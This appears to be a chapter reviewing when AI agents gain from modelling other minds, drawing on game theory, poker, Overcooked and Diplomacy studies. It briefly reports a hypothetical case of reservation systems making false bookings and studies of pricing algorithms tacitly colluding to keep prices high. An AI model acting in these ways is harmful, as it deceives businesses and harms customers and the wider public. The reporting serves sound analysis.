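Some of Gurney's evidence comes from John Miller's 2022 book *Ex Machina*, which describes simulations of finite state machines. A finite state machine has a fixed number of states and simple rules for moving between them. For example, a machine with two states could help a partner that helped last time and refuse one that didn't. Miller's machines evolved in response to one another and came to coordinate, cooperate and fight. As Gurney points out, we must accept either that these behaviours don't require theory of mind or that such machines have it.

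The machines succeeded because evolution eliminated the rules that did badly. An agent that has to choose well the first time can't rely on such selection, though a software agent might be able to test many versions of itself in simulation. The result also doesn't show whether a machine with theory of mind would have done better than the others.

People may mentalise less than they appear to. In one experiment, people responded faster to a picture of dots and a human figure when the figure's view matched their own. Psychologists took this as evidence that people automatically adopt others' perspectives. But people gained the same advantage when researchers replaced the figure with an arrow, to which they presumably attributed no beliefs. Cecilia Heyes uses the term submentalising for general processes, such as shifts of attention, that produce the same behaviour as mentalising with less effort.

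Programs can also imitate the results of mentalising by learning from records of human behaviour. *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI* (van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn, 2025) gives the example of Coloured Trails, a game in which players trade the coloured chips they need to cross a board. A program that used only statistics learned from human games negotiated about as well as an earlier program with explicit theory of mind. The chess program Maia learned to play like a person of a given strength. In positions with several sensible options, it predicts about half of a player's moves without representing what the player is thinking.

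Both programs are behavioural models that needed many examples of human play. Some of the people in those examples were probably mentalising, so the programs may have learned the results of that reasoning without having to do it themselves. This saves effort, but only where someone has already collected the examples.

### What an inaccurate model costs

A wrong model of another agent can do harm even if it takes little computation. Goodman and Lucas (2020), in *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?*, measured this effect in Ground War, a simple strategy game. Two armies fight over a map of eight to ten connected sites, each starting from one site with a force of 100.

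The experiments used two kinds of planning program. One repeatedly makes random changes to a plan of up to four moves and keeps the improvements. The other searches a tree of possible moves and concentrates on the promising ones. Each program could plan without an opponent model, assuming that the enemy would do nothing. Or it could assume that the enemy moved at random or followed one of several fixed sets of rules, such as attacking only with ten times its opponent's numbers. The tree-search program could also assume that the enemy searched as it did. Each kind of program had its own tournament, in which every pair of players met 500 times.

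| Opponent model | Average wins, plan-changing program | Average wins, tree-search program |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0% | 53.4% |
| Random moves | 51.2% | 53.4% |
| Fixed rules | 51.1–53.9% | 51.3–51.9% |
| Same method as its own | not tested | 54.5% |

The plan-changing program did best overall with no model, though an accurate model helped. Against one cautious opponent, it won 53.2% of games without a model and 57.0% with the right one. With a model of a bolder opponent that attacked at three to one, it won only 48.0%. On these figures, if the program had one of these two models, using it would be worthwhile only if the chance of it being the right one were at least 58%.

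The comparison favoured the programs with opponent models. Every program had 50 rounds of planning per decision, and using a model roughly doubled the time these rounds took. Even with the extra time, the programs with models often did worse. With equal time, the gap would probably have been wider.

The tree-search program tolerated errors better. Against the cautious opponent, every fixed-rule model improved its results, even the inaccurate ones. Goodman and Lucas suspected that errors affected the other program more because it commits to plans that depend on the enemy's moves several steps ahead. Shortening those plans helped only a little, so Goodman and Lucas couldn't fully explain the difference.

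These results come from one simple game, and the models didn't learn from what the opponent did. The models were also behavioural, so the results aren't direct evidence against theory of mind. But an agent that attributes beliefs and desires faces the same danger, since it can be wrong about either.

### How many levels to add

Recursive models can also go wrong when an agent overestimates how deeply its opponent is thinking. If a striker shoots to his right from habit, a level 1 goalkeeper makes the save. A level 3 goalkeeper expects the striker to foresee that dive and shoot left, so he dives that way and concedes. Yoshida, Dolan and Friston (2008) argue in *Game Theory of Mind* that when recursion has a limit, a player must estimate the opponent's level to respond as well as possible.

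Overestimating how deeply a partner reasons can also make an agent suspicious. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* simulated pairs of learning agents playing a game that mixed conflict with common interest. Agents that correctly judged their partner's depth of reasoning could protect themselves against deception. But agents that reasoned three steps deep distrusted even partners that acted at random, because they interpreted random behaviour as sophisticated deception.

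Harmen de Weerd and colleagues found that the value of extra levels of reasoning about other minds depends on the setting. In their simulated negotiations, reasoning about what others think you think helped when the environment was unpredictable. Gurney reports that it did more harm than good in simpler environments. Van der Meulen and colleagues, one of whom worked on those simulations, report that the benefit in Coloured Trails drops off after three levels. At the third level, you reason about how your partner will allow for your reasoning about them.

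An agent therefore needs a rule for when to stop. Gurney and Marsella (2026), in *The Theory of Mind Utility*, propose one for an agent that tries to explain another's behaviour by working out what the other has seen and heard, and which sources it trusts. For example, someone who sees a bag labelled "chocolate" will expect chocolate, unless a friend she trusts has told her that it contains popcorn. The agent gives each possible explanation a score f between 0 and 1 for how well it fits the behaviour. One way to combine the scores into an overall confidence is

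C = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)(1 − f₃)…

The expected gain from reasoning at level k is then

ΔC(k) = E[C with k levels] − E[C with k − 1 levels],

and the agent stops adding levels when this gain falls below a cost threshold. Its sophistication also sets a limit that it can't exceed.

Confidence is a doubtful measure of gain, however. Two incompatible explanations that each score 0.6 produce a confidence of 0.84. Gurney and Marsella accept that this shows only that the behaviour makes sense, and not that the best-scoring explanation is right. If the two explanations call for different responses, the agent still doesn't know what to do. An agent that cares about results should use a rule more like the one in Gurney's causal model, and add level k only if

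V(k) − V(k − 1) > c(k),

where V(k) is its best expected result with k levels and c(k) is the cost of the extra level.

For example, suppose a courier's expected payoff is 6 with no levels of modelling, 8 with one, 8.5 with two and 8.6 with three, and that successive levels cost 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6. The first level is worth adding because it gains 2, but the second is not, because it gains only 0.5 and costs 0.8. If the parcel were ten times as valuable, the second level would gain 5 and be worth adding, but the third would gain only 1, which is still less than its cost of 1.6.

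An agent that looks only one level ahead can stop too soon. Against a striker who foresees the usual dive and shoots left, a goalkeeper gains nothing from level 1 and must reach level 3 to make the save. The agent also has to estimate the gain from a level before doing the reasoning, and that estimate may be poor in an unfamiliar game.

### Whether evolution favours theory of mind

Evolutionary models offer another test, because strategies that earn more become more common in them. In the earliest one, Dale Stahl (1993) modelled an infinite population of competing players who reasoned to different depths. He assumed they knew how many others reasoned at each level, or at least at the levels below their own. Even so, the deeper reasoners did no better, and Stahl concluded that being right is as good as being smart. If reasoning also used resources, a player who happened to choose the right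 action without it would do better. Erik Mohlin (2012) found that shallow reasoners can survive alongside deeper ones under plausible conditions.

In *Theory of Mind*, Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) investigated whether the limited depth of human reasoning might be an adaptation. Their players met repeatedly and learned to predict each other's behaviour. Deeper theory of mind helped in competitive games but not in cooperative ones.

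*Evolution of a theory of mind* (Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues, 2024) gives its players less information and no ability to learn. They take turns in the centipede game, where a pot starts at 0.5 and doubles every turn. On each turn, a player either passes or takes 80% of the pot, which ends the game and leaves the rest to the other player. In the four-turn version, the second player gets 3.2 if she takes on the last turn. If she passes, she gets 1.6 and the first player gets 6.4. She should therefore take, so the first player should take on the turn before. By the same reasoning, he should take on the first turn, though he gets only 0.4. Real people rarely do this, and most experimental games end between a third and two thirds of the way through.

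Each simulated player begins with a belief about when to take and then reasons for a fixed number of levels. For example, suppose a player starts out planning to take on turn 3 and reasons for two levels. She expects the other player to anticipate this and take on turn 2, so she takes on turn 1. At each level there is some chance of being off by one turn. The simulation includes no other penalty for reasoning.

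In a population of 500, players who reasoned became common under a wide range of conditions. The error rate that best matched human behaviour was about 19%. The players also came to start with the optimistic belief that the game would last longer than it usually did, and their reasoning then led them to take the pot earlier. *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, includes a summary of the six-turn results, in which players most often reasoned two levels deep and least often more than three. When the pot didn't grow, evolution favoured players who reasoned little or not at all.

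A follow-up, *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains* (Saponara, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), explains why reasoning depth stays limited even though deeper reasoning carries no penalty. Errors at one level carry over to the next. With an error rate of 19% per level, the chance of reasoning without any error is 81% for one level, 66% for two and 43% for four. Under strong selection, the whole population ended up reasoning just one level deep, with errors that tended towards waiting longer. With an error rate of 6%, two levels became the most common depth.

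Some players in this model didn't reason and simply aimed for the largest payoff in the game. In one analysis, the population settled at 40% of these players and 60% who used one level of reasoning. As the error rate rose further, the players who didn't reason took over. The strategy of taking on the first turn almost disappeared, because a player gains more by waiting and exploiting others' mistakes.

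Errors in reasoning therefore limit how many levels are worth using, much as the effort of reasoning does. A machine that made fewer errors could probably benefit from more levels, but the models don't show how many, partly because every reasoning player in them assumes that others reason exactly one level less. The models also fix each player's beliefs in advance, so they cover how far to reason from a belief about someone, but not whether it is useful to find out what that person is like.

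How accurately a player needs to model others also depends on what the player wants. Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour in the Centipede Game*, note that cooperative people need more accurate beliefs about others than individualists do, because others may exploit them. An individualist is likely to defect whatever he believes about the other player. If he would defect in every case, modelling the other player is of no use to him.

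### Modelling only what affects the goal

Frans Oliehoek and colleagues have developed influence-based abstraction, a general method for working out what an agent can leave out of its model of others. The agent first identifies the variables that matter for its own decisions, then the outside variables that directly affect them, called influence sources. To plan as well as possible, it needs only the probabilities of the influence sources over time, given the relevant parts of its own history. It doesn't need to represent the other agents' beliefs and desires.

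For example, a controller for the traffic lights at one junction has to predict how many cars will arrive on each road. It can ignore where the drivers are going and how the lights at the next junction work, except as these affect the arrivals. Similarly, if ten drivers use the courier's two roads and each can be in one of six moods, there are about 60 million combinations, but the courier needs to know only how likely each road is to be open.

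The method shows how changing an agent's goal changes what it has to model. The drivers are not influence sources for the courier who only wants a photograph of the hill. But when a courier wants to leave a driver satisfied, the driver's satisfaction is part of the local problem, so any abstraction that preserves the goal must include it.

Goodman and Lucas mention related evidence from planning programs that learn how their environment works. These programs can do better if they learn to predict what matters for their reward instead of everything that will happen next.

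Finding the exact probabilities can be as hard as solving the whole problem, because knowing whether a road will be open still requires predicting what the drivers will do. The courier might do this by counting, or might need to understand why the drivers stop where they do. If the drivers react to the courier's earlier trips, the probabilities depend on a long history. The method identifies which predictions the agent needs, but does not show whether theory of mind is the best way to make them.

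### When past behaviour stops being a guide

The strongest reason to attribute beliefs and goals to other agents is that it helps predict what they will do when circumstances change. Suppose a driver blocks road A on weekdays because he buys breakfast at a bakery there. A courier who has only counted the driver's stops can predict them well until the bakery moves to road B, but will then keep avoiding road A. A courier who knows why the driver stops can predict the change before seeing it, and can also make a reasonable first guess about where a new driver will stop if that driver asks where to get breakfast.

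We can roughly estimate this advantage. Suppose both couriers average 8 per trip while nothing changes. After each change, the one who relies on counting averages 6 for the ten trips it takes to learn the new pattern, a loss of 20. If understanding the driver takes extra effort equivalent to a loss of 60, it is worthwhile only if there are more than three changes. So a courier should learn what drivers want only if they often meet new drivers or new roads, and should otherwise count.

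The research on simpler methods partly supports this reply. Van der Meulen and colleagues describe cooperative counting tasks in which partners had to reason explicitly about each other to establish a strategy, but could then follow it without doing so as long as the rules and the partner stayed the same. De Weerd's negotiators also gained most from theory of mind in unpredictable environments. Past behaviour is also a poor guide when someone is being deceptive, since a con man can be honest about small sums until someone trusts him with a large one.

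However, attributing goals can lead to wrong predictions. If the driver stops on road A out of habit and no longer cares about breakfast, the courier who reasons about the driver's motives will wrongly expect him to follow the bakery when it moves. The courier could also use a behavioural model to predict the effect of the move, without considering desires, if he had noticed that drivers tend to stop near bakeries.

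Whether modelling is worth the effort also depends on what the agent already has. A language model has models of people from its training, so the effort of 60 in the courier's calculation might be much smaller for it. Using those models still takes computing time, though, and they can still be wrong about a particular person.

Van der Meulen and colleagues recommend that AI systems rely on scripts and simple rules by default and reason about others' mental states only when needed, as people often do. In their example, someone busy in a hot office gets up without thinking to open a window because a colleague asks. He then notices that she is sitting closer to the window and starts to wonder why she asked him.

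An agent can wait for a prediction to fail before modelling another's mind if it will notice the failure and finding out late does little harm. A courier who waits loses a parcel or two. But a con man's target may lose his savings before the con man does anything suspicious, so he has a reason to think about the con man's motives while everything still seems normal.

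## How conflict and common interest change the gain

How useful it is to model another agent depends on that agent's goal as well as one's own. A con man gains if his target misunderstands him, whereas a colleague who asks someone to open a window wants to be understood. In the courier's case, the other driver chose where to stop for reasons unrelated to the courier. A driver who wanted the delivery to fail would choose his road with the courier in mind, and one who wanted it to succeed would try to be easy to predict.

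### Three games

Game theorists describe such situations with a payoff table, which lists what each player gets for every combination of choices. A player's best response is the choice that earns it the most, given what the other does. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's choice is a best response to the other's.

In matching pennies, the agent and another player each show heads or tails at the same time. The agent wins 1 from the other player if the coins match and loses 1 to the other player if they don't. The agent's payoff comes first in each cell.

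| | Other shows heads | Other shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent shows heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Agent shows tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and the agent wins 1 if the sides match and loses 1 if they don't. Whichever sides they show, one player would have done better by showing the other side, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal chances. An agent that does this averages 0 against anyone, because it matches half the time whatever the other player shows. If the agent learns from a model that the other player shows heads 70% of the time, it can always show heads, winning seven rounds in ten and losing three. It then averages 0.4 a round instead of 0, so the model is worth 0.4 a round. The model is worth nothing against a player who shows both sides equally often and in no pattern, because no choice does better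 than 0 against that player.

In a coordination game, both players want to match. For example, two drivers who meet on an unmarked lane can pass each other if both keep left or both keep right. Suppose each gets 1 if they match and 0 otherwise, and the agent thinks the other driver is equally likely to follow either convention. The agent gets 0.5 on average by guessing and 1 by knowing the convention, so an accurate model of the other driver is worth 0.5. With ten equally likely conventions, guessing would get only 0.1 on average, and the model would be worth 0.9.

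The agent wants to match the other player in both games. A driver who also wants to match has no reason to hide which side he keeps to, but a player who wants to avoid a match has a strong reason to drop any habit the agent could use to predict him.

The third game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or defect.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
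| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, the agent gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, the agent gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So if they meet only once and the other player has already decided, the agent does best by defecting whatever it predicts, and even a perfect prediction wouldn't increase its payoff. The other player's choice changes a defecting agent's payoff by 4, but it doesn't change which action is best.

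Repetition changes this, because the other player can respond to what the agent does. Suppose the agent plays ten rounds and is equally likely to face a player who always defects or one who cooperates first and then copies the agent's last move. The best fixed sequence of moves earns an average total payoff of 16.5. An agent that knows from the start which player it faces averages 21. It gets 10 from the defector and 32 from the copier, by cooperating with the copier nine times and then defecting. An agent that has to learn this by watching the first round averages 20.5, only 0.5 less than if it had known from the start.

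Common interest doesn't always make it useful to model the other agent. If two people want to move a stuck car and every push helps, each should push without wondering what the other will do.

### What the minimax theorem guarantees

In matching pennies, the agent could protect itself without knowing anything about its opponent. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that something similar holds for every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many choices. In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the others lose. Let p stand for the probabilities with which the agent makes its choices, q for the other player's, and u(p, q) for the agent's average result. The minimax theorem states that

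max_p min_q u(p, q) = min_q max_p u(p, q) = v.

The first expression is the most that the agent can be sure of if the other player knows p and responds as harmfully as possible. The second is the lowest result to which the other player can hold the agent, even if the agent knows q. The theorem states that these are the same number, v, called the value of the game. In matching pennies, if p and q are the two players' chances of showing heads,

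u(p, q) = (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

Setting p to one half makes this 0 whatever q is, and the other player can make it 0 whatever p is by setting q to one half, so v is 0.

An agent that can work out its safe strategy is therefore sure of averaging at least v, whoever it plays. If the opponent also plays safely, even a perfect model of how often the opponent makes each choice can't raise the agent's average above v. Any gain from such a model comes from the opponent's mistakes. In matching pennies, this gain is 0.4 against someone who shows heads 70% of the time and 0.1 if they show heads 55% of the time.

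In a game that favours the other side, v is negative, so the guarantee only limits the agent's loss to |v|. Playing safely may also earn less than the agent could have won from a weak opponent. But in many games, a safe player still benefits from the opponent's mistakes. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a program chooses the option that will earn it at least 3 against a good opponent, and gets 7 because its human opponent blunders.

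When both players instead receive the same payoff, the program chooses an option that would earn each of them 8 if the human made the best reply. The human blunders again, and both get 1, the worst result in the game. Assuming that the other player will choose well is safe when the players compete, but it can be a serious mistake when they cooperate.

In a coordination game, an agent can still guarantee itself an average payoff, but only half of what the two could get. If a driver picks a side of the lane at random, it will match the other driver half the time, whatever the other does. Playing its part in an equilibrium is not safe. "Both keep left" is an equilibrium, but an agent that keeps left gets 0 when it meets someone who keeps right. In a two-player zero-sum game, by contrast, a strategy that belongs to any equilibrium guarantees at least v.

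### Poker without a model of the opponent

In 2019 Pluribus, a program that Carnegie Mellon University researchers developed with Facebook, beat leading professionals at six-player Texas hold'em. The university reported that Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, from a pool of 13 who had each won over a million dollars at poker. According to Science News' *Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker*, it won about $480 per 100 hands on average, roughly what top professionals hope to win from weaker players.

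Pluribus looked several moves ahead and considered different strategies that the other players might adopt, but it didn't learn which of them a particular player tended to use. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) gives two reasons. A player who departs from equilibrium to exploit someone else's habits usually becomes exploitable too, and the opponent could change strategy at any moment. Except in small games, the available methods for exploiting opponents also needed data from too many hands to compete with people. Brown pointed out in Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em* that the professionals had time to watch Pluribus and adapt to it, but they still lost.

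The minimax theorem doesn't cover six-player games, so nothing guaranteed this result. Brown and Sandholm also note that nobody knows a fast general method for finding an equilibrium in games that have more than two players or aren't zero-sum. The experiment shows that a program could win a lot of money without modelling individual opponents, but a player who also noticed who folded too easily might have won more.

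### Cooking with a stranger

Carroll and colleagues tested the opposite case with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they make soup from three onions, plate it and deliver it. Each delivery earns both cooks 20 points. Carroll's team trained some programs only with copies of themselves or with a population of similar programs. They trained another with a model that imitated people, built from recordings of about 16 pairs of human players in each kitchen layout.

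Sixty people then each cooked with one kind of program in five kitchens. The program trained with the human model scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the programs trained with copies of themselves usually acted as if everyone would go round in the same direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In another kitchen, one of these programs waited for the person to deliver soup from the top pot while the person was filling the bottom one.

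The advantage was smaller with real people than with simulated ones. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned the programs' odd habits and worked around them, which the simulated partner couldn't do. The model's accuracy also mattered. A planning program did well with an exact model of its simulated partner but got stuck in loops with a slightly different one.

These results might come from more varied training rather than from the partner's resemblance to people. A partner that imitates people behaves less regularly than a copy of the program, so training with it exposes the program to more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely, but proposed testing it by training one program in many different kitchens, so that it couldn't rely on a habit that suits only one of them.

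### Unfamiliar partners in unfamiliar kitchens

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, ran an experiment much like the one Carroll and colleagues had proposed. They trained a program with copies of itself, but in kitchens drawn at random from an enormous number of possible layouts. They then tested it with 80 people in two difficult kitchens it had not trained in. It scored higher than a program that had trained in those kitchens with varied partners.

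This suggests that part of the apparent benefit of a human model comes from variety. The program had learned to keep out of people's way, and it collided with them less often than any of the others did. Keeping out of the way works with most partners, so an agent that does this gains less from learning what a particular partner is like.

Predictions were still useful. The highest-scoring program had learned to predict its partner's actions, and had trained in the test kitchens with a partner that sometimes acted at random. But people preferred working with the program trained in many kitchens. Jha and colleagues suggest that this program sometimes scored lower because it adapted to people who were playing badly.

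Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found a task where training in varied surroundings was not enough for good coordination with new partners. Two agents earn a reward only if both go to the same one of two places and stay there, which is close to the coordination game. When tested with new partners and new locations, a program trained by the method of Jha and colleagues scored about half as much as one that had also trained with varied partners. Programs that train separately can form different habits about which place to choose, even if each has practised in many locations.

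Their own program trained with six partners, including early and half-trained versions of each, and learned to predict its surroundings one step ahead. These depend partly on what the partner does, so the task encourages the program to represent the partner as well as the kitchen. In an experiment with 73 people, it outscored the five other programs in both kitchens tested. The experiment didn't include the program that had scored highest in the 2025 study, so we can't tell which of the two is better with people.

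Zhang and colleagues could estimate a partner's skill from the program's internal state, and the estimate became more accurate as a game went on. The program also used this information to choose between pots. With a skilled partner, it put its onion in the nearest pot, apparently predicting that the partner would add another. With a beginner, it tended to use the pot that needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup would start cooking. When the researchers removed the prediction task, the program performed worse with unfamiliar programs. But it seems to have learned only roughly how good its partner was, without representing the partner's particular intentions. The results are therefore evidence that a simple behavioural model is useful, but they don't show how much mentalising would add.

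*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes another program that uses type-based reasoning, with partner types it learned in training. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), training with a range of imperfect partners also helped a program work with people.

A program that has trained with partners pursuing one goal in many ways may still fail with a partner who has a different goal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and tries to make tomato soup. The program had trained only with partners that made the highest-scoring soup, which contained onions, so it added onions to the person's tomatoes and the soup earned nothing. The game gave both cooks the same score, but the person also cared about avoiding onions, which the score didn't measure.

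### Diplomacy, where allies are also rivals

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players fight for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player needs 18 to win. Everyone writes down their orders and reveals them at the same time. One player's army can support another player's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly. Only one player can win, but winning without help is very hard. In the "no-press" version, the players can't talk, so they have to show through their moves whom they want to work with.

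In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA entirely by having it play against itself. In 26 games of a two-player version of Diplomacy against top players, it averaged 87% of the points, or 78% after a correction for luck. The players could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand. The minimax theorem covers this kind of game, and DORA needed no model of people to win it.

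DORA did much worse with seven players, where an average player would expect a seventh of the points, or 14.3%. One DORA playing against six copies of SearchBot, a program based on human games, scored 11%. One SearchBot playing against six DORAs scored only 1.1%. The researchers also trained a second DORA from a different random starting point. Each version did badly against six copies of the other, scoring 7.5% and 3.2%. They seem to have learned different conventions for working together.

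Seven-player Diplomacy and six-player poker are both zero-sum games that the theorem doesn't cover. Self-play training was enough for poker, where players have little need for allies, but not for Diplomacy. So the number of players seems to matter less than how much they need to coordinate.

A year later, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, added a model of human play. They learned from past games what a person would probably do in each position. During planning, their program Diplodocus assumed that each player was trying to maximise

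average reward − λ × distance from typical human play.

The larger a player's λ, the more it follows human habits instead of calculating which move will earn the most. Diplodocus modelled players as having different values of λ, but chose its own moves with a very small one. It could therefore account for human behaviour in others without copying their weaknesses.

In a tournament, four programs played 50 games each. Each game had one program and six people, who didn't know which player was the program.

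| Program | What it assumed about the other players | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Human habits combined with calculation | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, but with some players much less bound by habit | 26% |
| BRBot | Exact imitation of human play | 23% |
| DORA | That they would play as it did | 13% |

The standard errors are 3 to 4 percentage points, so the gap between DORA and the two versions of Diplodocus is fairly convincing, but the gap between Diplodocus and BRBot could be due to chance. BRBot also did worse in a larger set of games among programs, scoring 18% compared with 28–29% for the two versions of Diplodocus. It had been trained to play the best response to a model of human players that made more blunders than real people do. The model helped BRBot, but BRBot relied too heavily on the model's mistakes.

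### When the other agents adapt

DORA could beat top players in the two-player game, but Bakhtin and colleagues trained another program specifically to beat a fixed version of it, and that program won 90.5% of the time. It still won 85.8% of the time when DORA searched for additional moves during play. An opponent can therefore gain a lot from modeling even a very strong player, although DORA couldn't change its strategy in response, as a person might.

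In matching pennies, an agent that always shows heads against a player who shows heads 70% of the time wins an average of 0.4 a round, but it becomes predictable. After 100 rounds, it will have won about 40. If the other player then notices and always shows tails, the agent will lose it all in the next 40 rounds unless it changes too. If the agent instead showed heads only 60% of the time, it would lose at most 0.2 a round on average after the other player noticed, but it would gain only 0.08 a round before then. It would have to go unnoticed for 500 rounds to win 40. The total value of a model therefore depends on how long the other player keeps its habit.

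In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) extend this argument to AI systems at work in society. They call the exploitation of past patterns "self-undermining", because it gives other agents a reason to change the behaviour that produced those patterns. In their hypothetical example, competing reservation systems learn to make false bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and the evening ends with empty tables and hundreds of people who can't get dinner. They argue that the more aggressively a system exploits a pattern, the sooner others will adapt.

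Trivedi and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that a capable agent could also predict the adaptation. There are no past data on how people will respond to a kind of system that has never existed. People may also change their behaviour because they know someone is predicting it. And when many people, institutions and programs respond to one another, the number of possible combinations soon becomes too large to model.

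These reasons seem strong for a system that deals with millions of people, but weaker for a contest between two players who know each other well. A goalkeeper who has just saved a shot to the right can reasonably guess that the striker will consider shooting left next time. Trivedi and colleagues also note that AI systems can change in days, while organisations may take months. A fast-learning agent might therefore gain by exploiting one habit after another, even if none lasts. Their paper is an argument supported by examples and earlier research, so we can't tell from it how quickly such gains would disappear in practice.

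Adaptation has the opposite effect in a coordination game. If another driver learns that the agent keeps left, he will keep left too, which makes him easier for the agent to predict. The agent may not even need a model of him, because his model of the agent is enough for them to coordinate. The people who learned to step around Carroll and colleagues' inflexible cooks adapted in the same way.

Sellers in a market have both conflicting and common interests, since they compete for customers but would all benefit from higher prices. Trivedi and colleagues cite studies in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. Each algorithm adapted to the others, and the high prices lasted because they were profitable for the sellers, who set them, even though customers would have gained from lower ones.

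## When an agent does better by not modelling others

The pricing algorithms profited because each could count on the others to respond to it, but an agent can also lose when others count on its response. If a rival knows that the agent will predict the rival's move and choose the best response, the rival can pick a move to which the best response is to give way. The agent may then do better with no model of the rival, or with one that nobody knows about.

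### Chicken against a known predictor

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The agent's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Rival swerves | Rival goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Agent swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Agent goes straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If neither driver can predict the other, there is an equilibrium in which each goes straight half the time. The agent then averages 2 whether it swerves (3 or 1) or goes straight (4 or 0), and the same is true for its rival, so neither driver can gain by changing.

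If the agent has a perfect predictor and the rival knows it, the rival can work out that the agent will swerve when it predicts "straight", because 1 is better than 0, and go straight when it predicts "swerve", because 4 is better than 3. The rival therefore goes straight, which gets it 4, rather than swerving, which would get it only 1. The agent swerves and gets 1, compared with 2 without the predictor, so the predictor is worth 1 − 2 = −1 even if it took no effort to build.

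If the rival didn't know about the predictor, it would still go straight half the time. The agent would get 4 when the rival swerved and 1 when it didn't, for an average of 2.5. The predictor therefore raises the agent's average by 0.5 if it is secret, but lowers it by 1 if the rival knows about it.

By Good's theorem, free information can't hurt an agent choosing alone, because the agent can ignore what it learns. The agent in Chicken can also ignore its prediction, but by then the rival is already going straight, so choosing at random would earn the agent only 0.5. Ignoring the prediction would help only if the agent could convince the rival in advance that it would do so. The rival has good reason to doubt this, because the agent will do better by using the prediction when it has to choose.

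The rival doesn't have to be certain that the agent can predict, either. Suppose both drivers know the probability that it can. Below a quarter, agents without a predictor can keep the rival indifferent between swerving and going straight by going straight more often themselves, so the rival can still choose each move half the time. At a quarter, they would have to go straight every time. Above a quarter, the only equilibrium is for the rival to go straight, so the agent gets 1 whether it can predict or not. An agent that can't predict can therefore do worse because its rival thinks it might.

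*Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) describes the same effect in a market with two manufacturers. For example, suppose the price is 12 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. If the firms choose output at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If the second firm sees the first firm's output before choosing its own, the first can make 6 units. The second firm's best reply is to make 3, so the price falls to 3, and the firms earn 18 and 9. The second firm would like to threaten to make 4 units whatever it sees, but once the first has made 6, carrying out the threat would earn it 8 instead of 9.

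### Which goals make information harmful

Information about the world can also hurt the players if they all have it. For example, two players guess aloud, one after the other, whether a hidden card is red or black. If they make the same guess, each gets 2. If they differ, the one who is right gets 6 and the other gets nothing. When neither knows the colour, the second player does best to contradict the first, and each gets 3 on average. When both know it, both name the right colour and each gets 2.

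Someone outside the game who knew the colour could profit, since each player would pay up to 1 to keep him from announcing it. *On the value of information in a strategic conflict* (Kamien, Tauman and Zamir, 1990) studies such an outsider, called a maven. It measures how far he can manipulate the players, and calculates what his information is worth, from the set of outcomes that he can turn into the game's only equilibrium by choosing what to tell them.

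Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objects to the usual way of showing that information hurts, which compares the equilibria of two different games. In Chicken, the first game has no predictor and the second has one that everyone knows about, so the rival's knowledge changes along with the agent's. Neyman combines both into one larger game and proves that a player can't be worse off in equilibrium when that player's information alone improves. In the example of the uncertain rival, when the probability of a predictor is low and the rival mixes equally, an agent with a predictor gets 2.5 and one without gets 2. When the probability is high, both get 1, because the rival's belief in the predictor hurts the agent whether or not it has one.

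This seems right, but it doesn't help an agent that can't keep its abilities secret, which needs to know when it is safe for others to find out about them. *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) gives a condition under which everyone gains from more information. The game must have one combination of payoffs that is at least as good for every player as any other in the game. That combination is then an equilibrium, and no equilibrium with less information is better for anyone. In the coordination game, both drivers get 1 if they keep to the same side and neither can get more, so each should be glad if the other can predict its choice. The result guarantees that the best equilibrium exists, but not that players will find it.

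Chicken has no such combination, because each driver's favourite outcome is bad for the other. Bassan and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If a range of possible payoffs (technically, a convex polyhedron) has no single point that is best for everyone, then there is a game with that range in which some player prefers an equilibrium with less information to every equilibrium with more.

The minimax theorem implies that in a two-player zero-sum game, an agent that gains a predictor can still guarantee itself the same average payoff, even if the other player finds out. Information that the other player knows the agent has can therefore lower the agent's equilibrium payoff only if their interests partly conflict and partly agree. In Chicken, for example, both drivers want to avoid a crash, and the rival exploits the agent's wish to avoid one.

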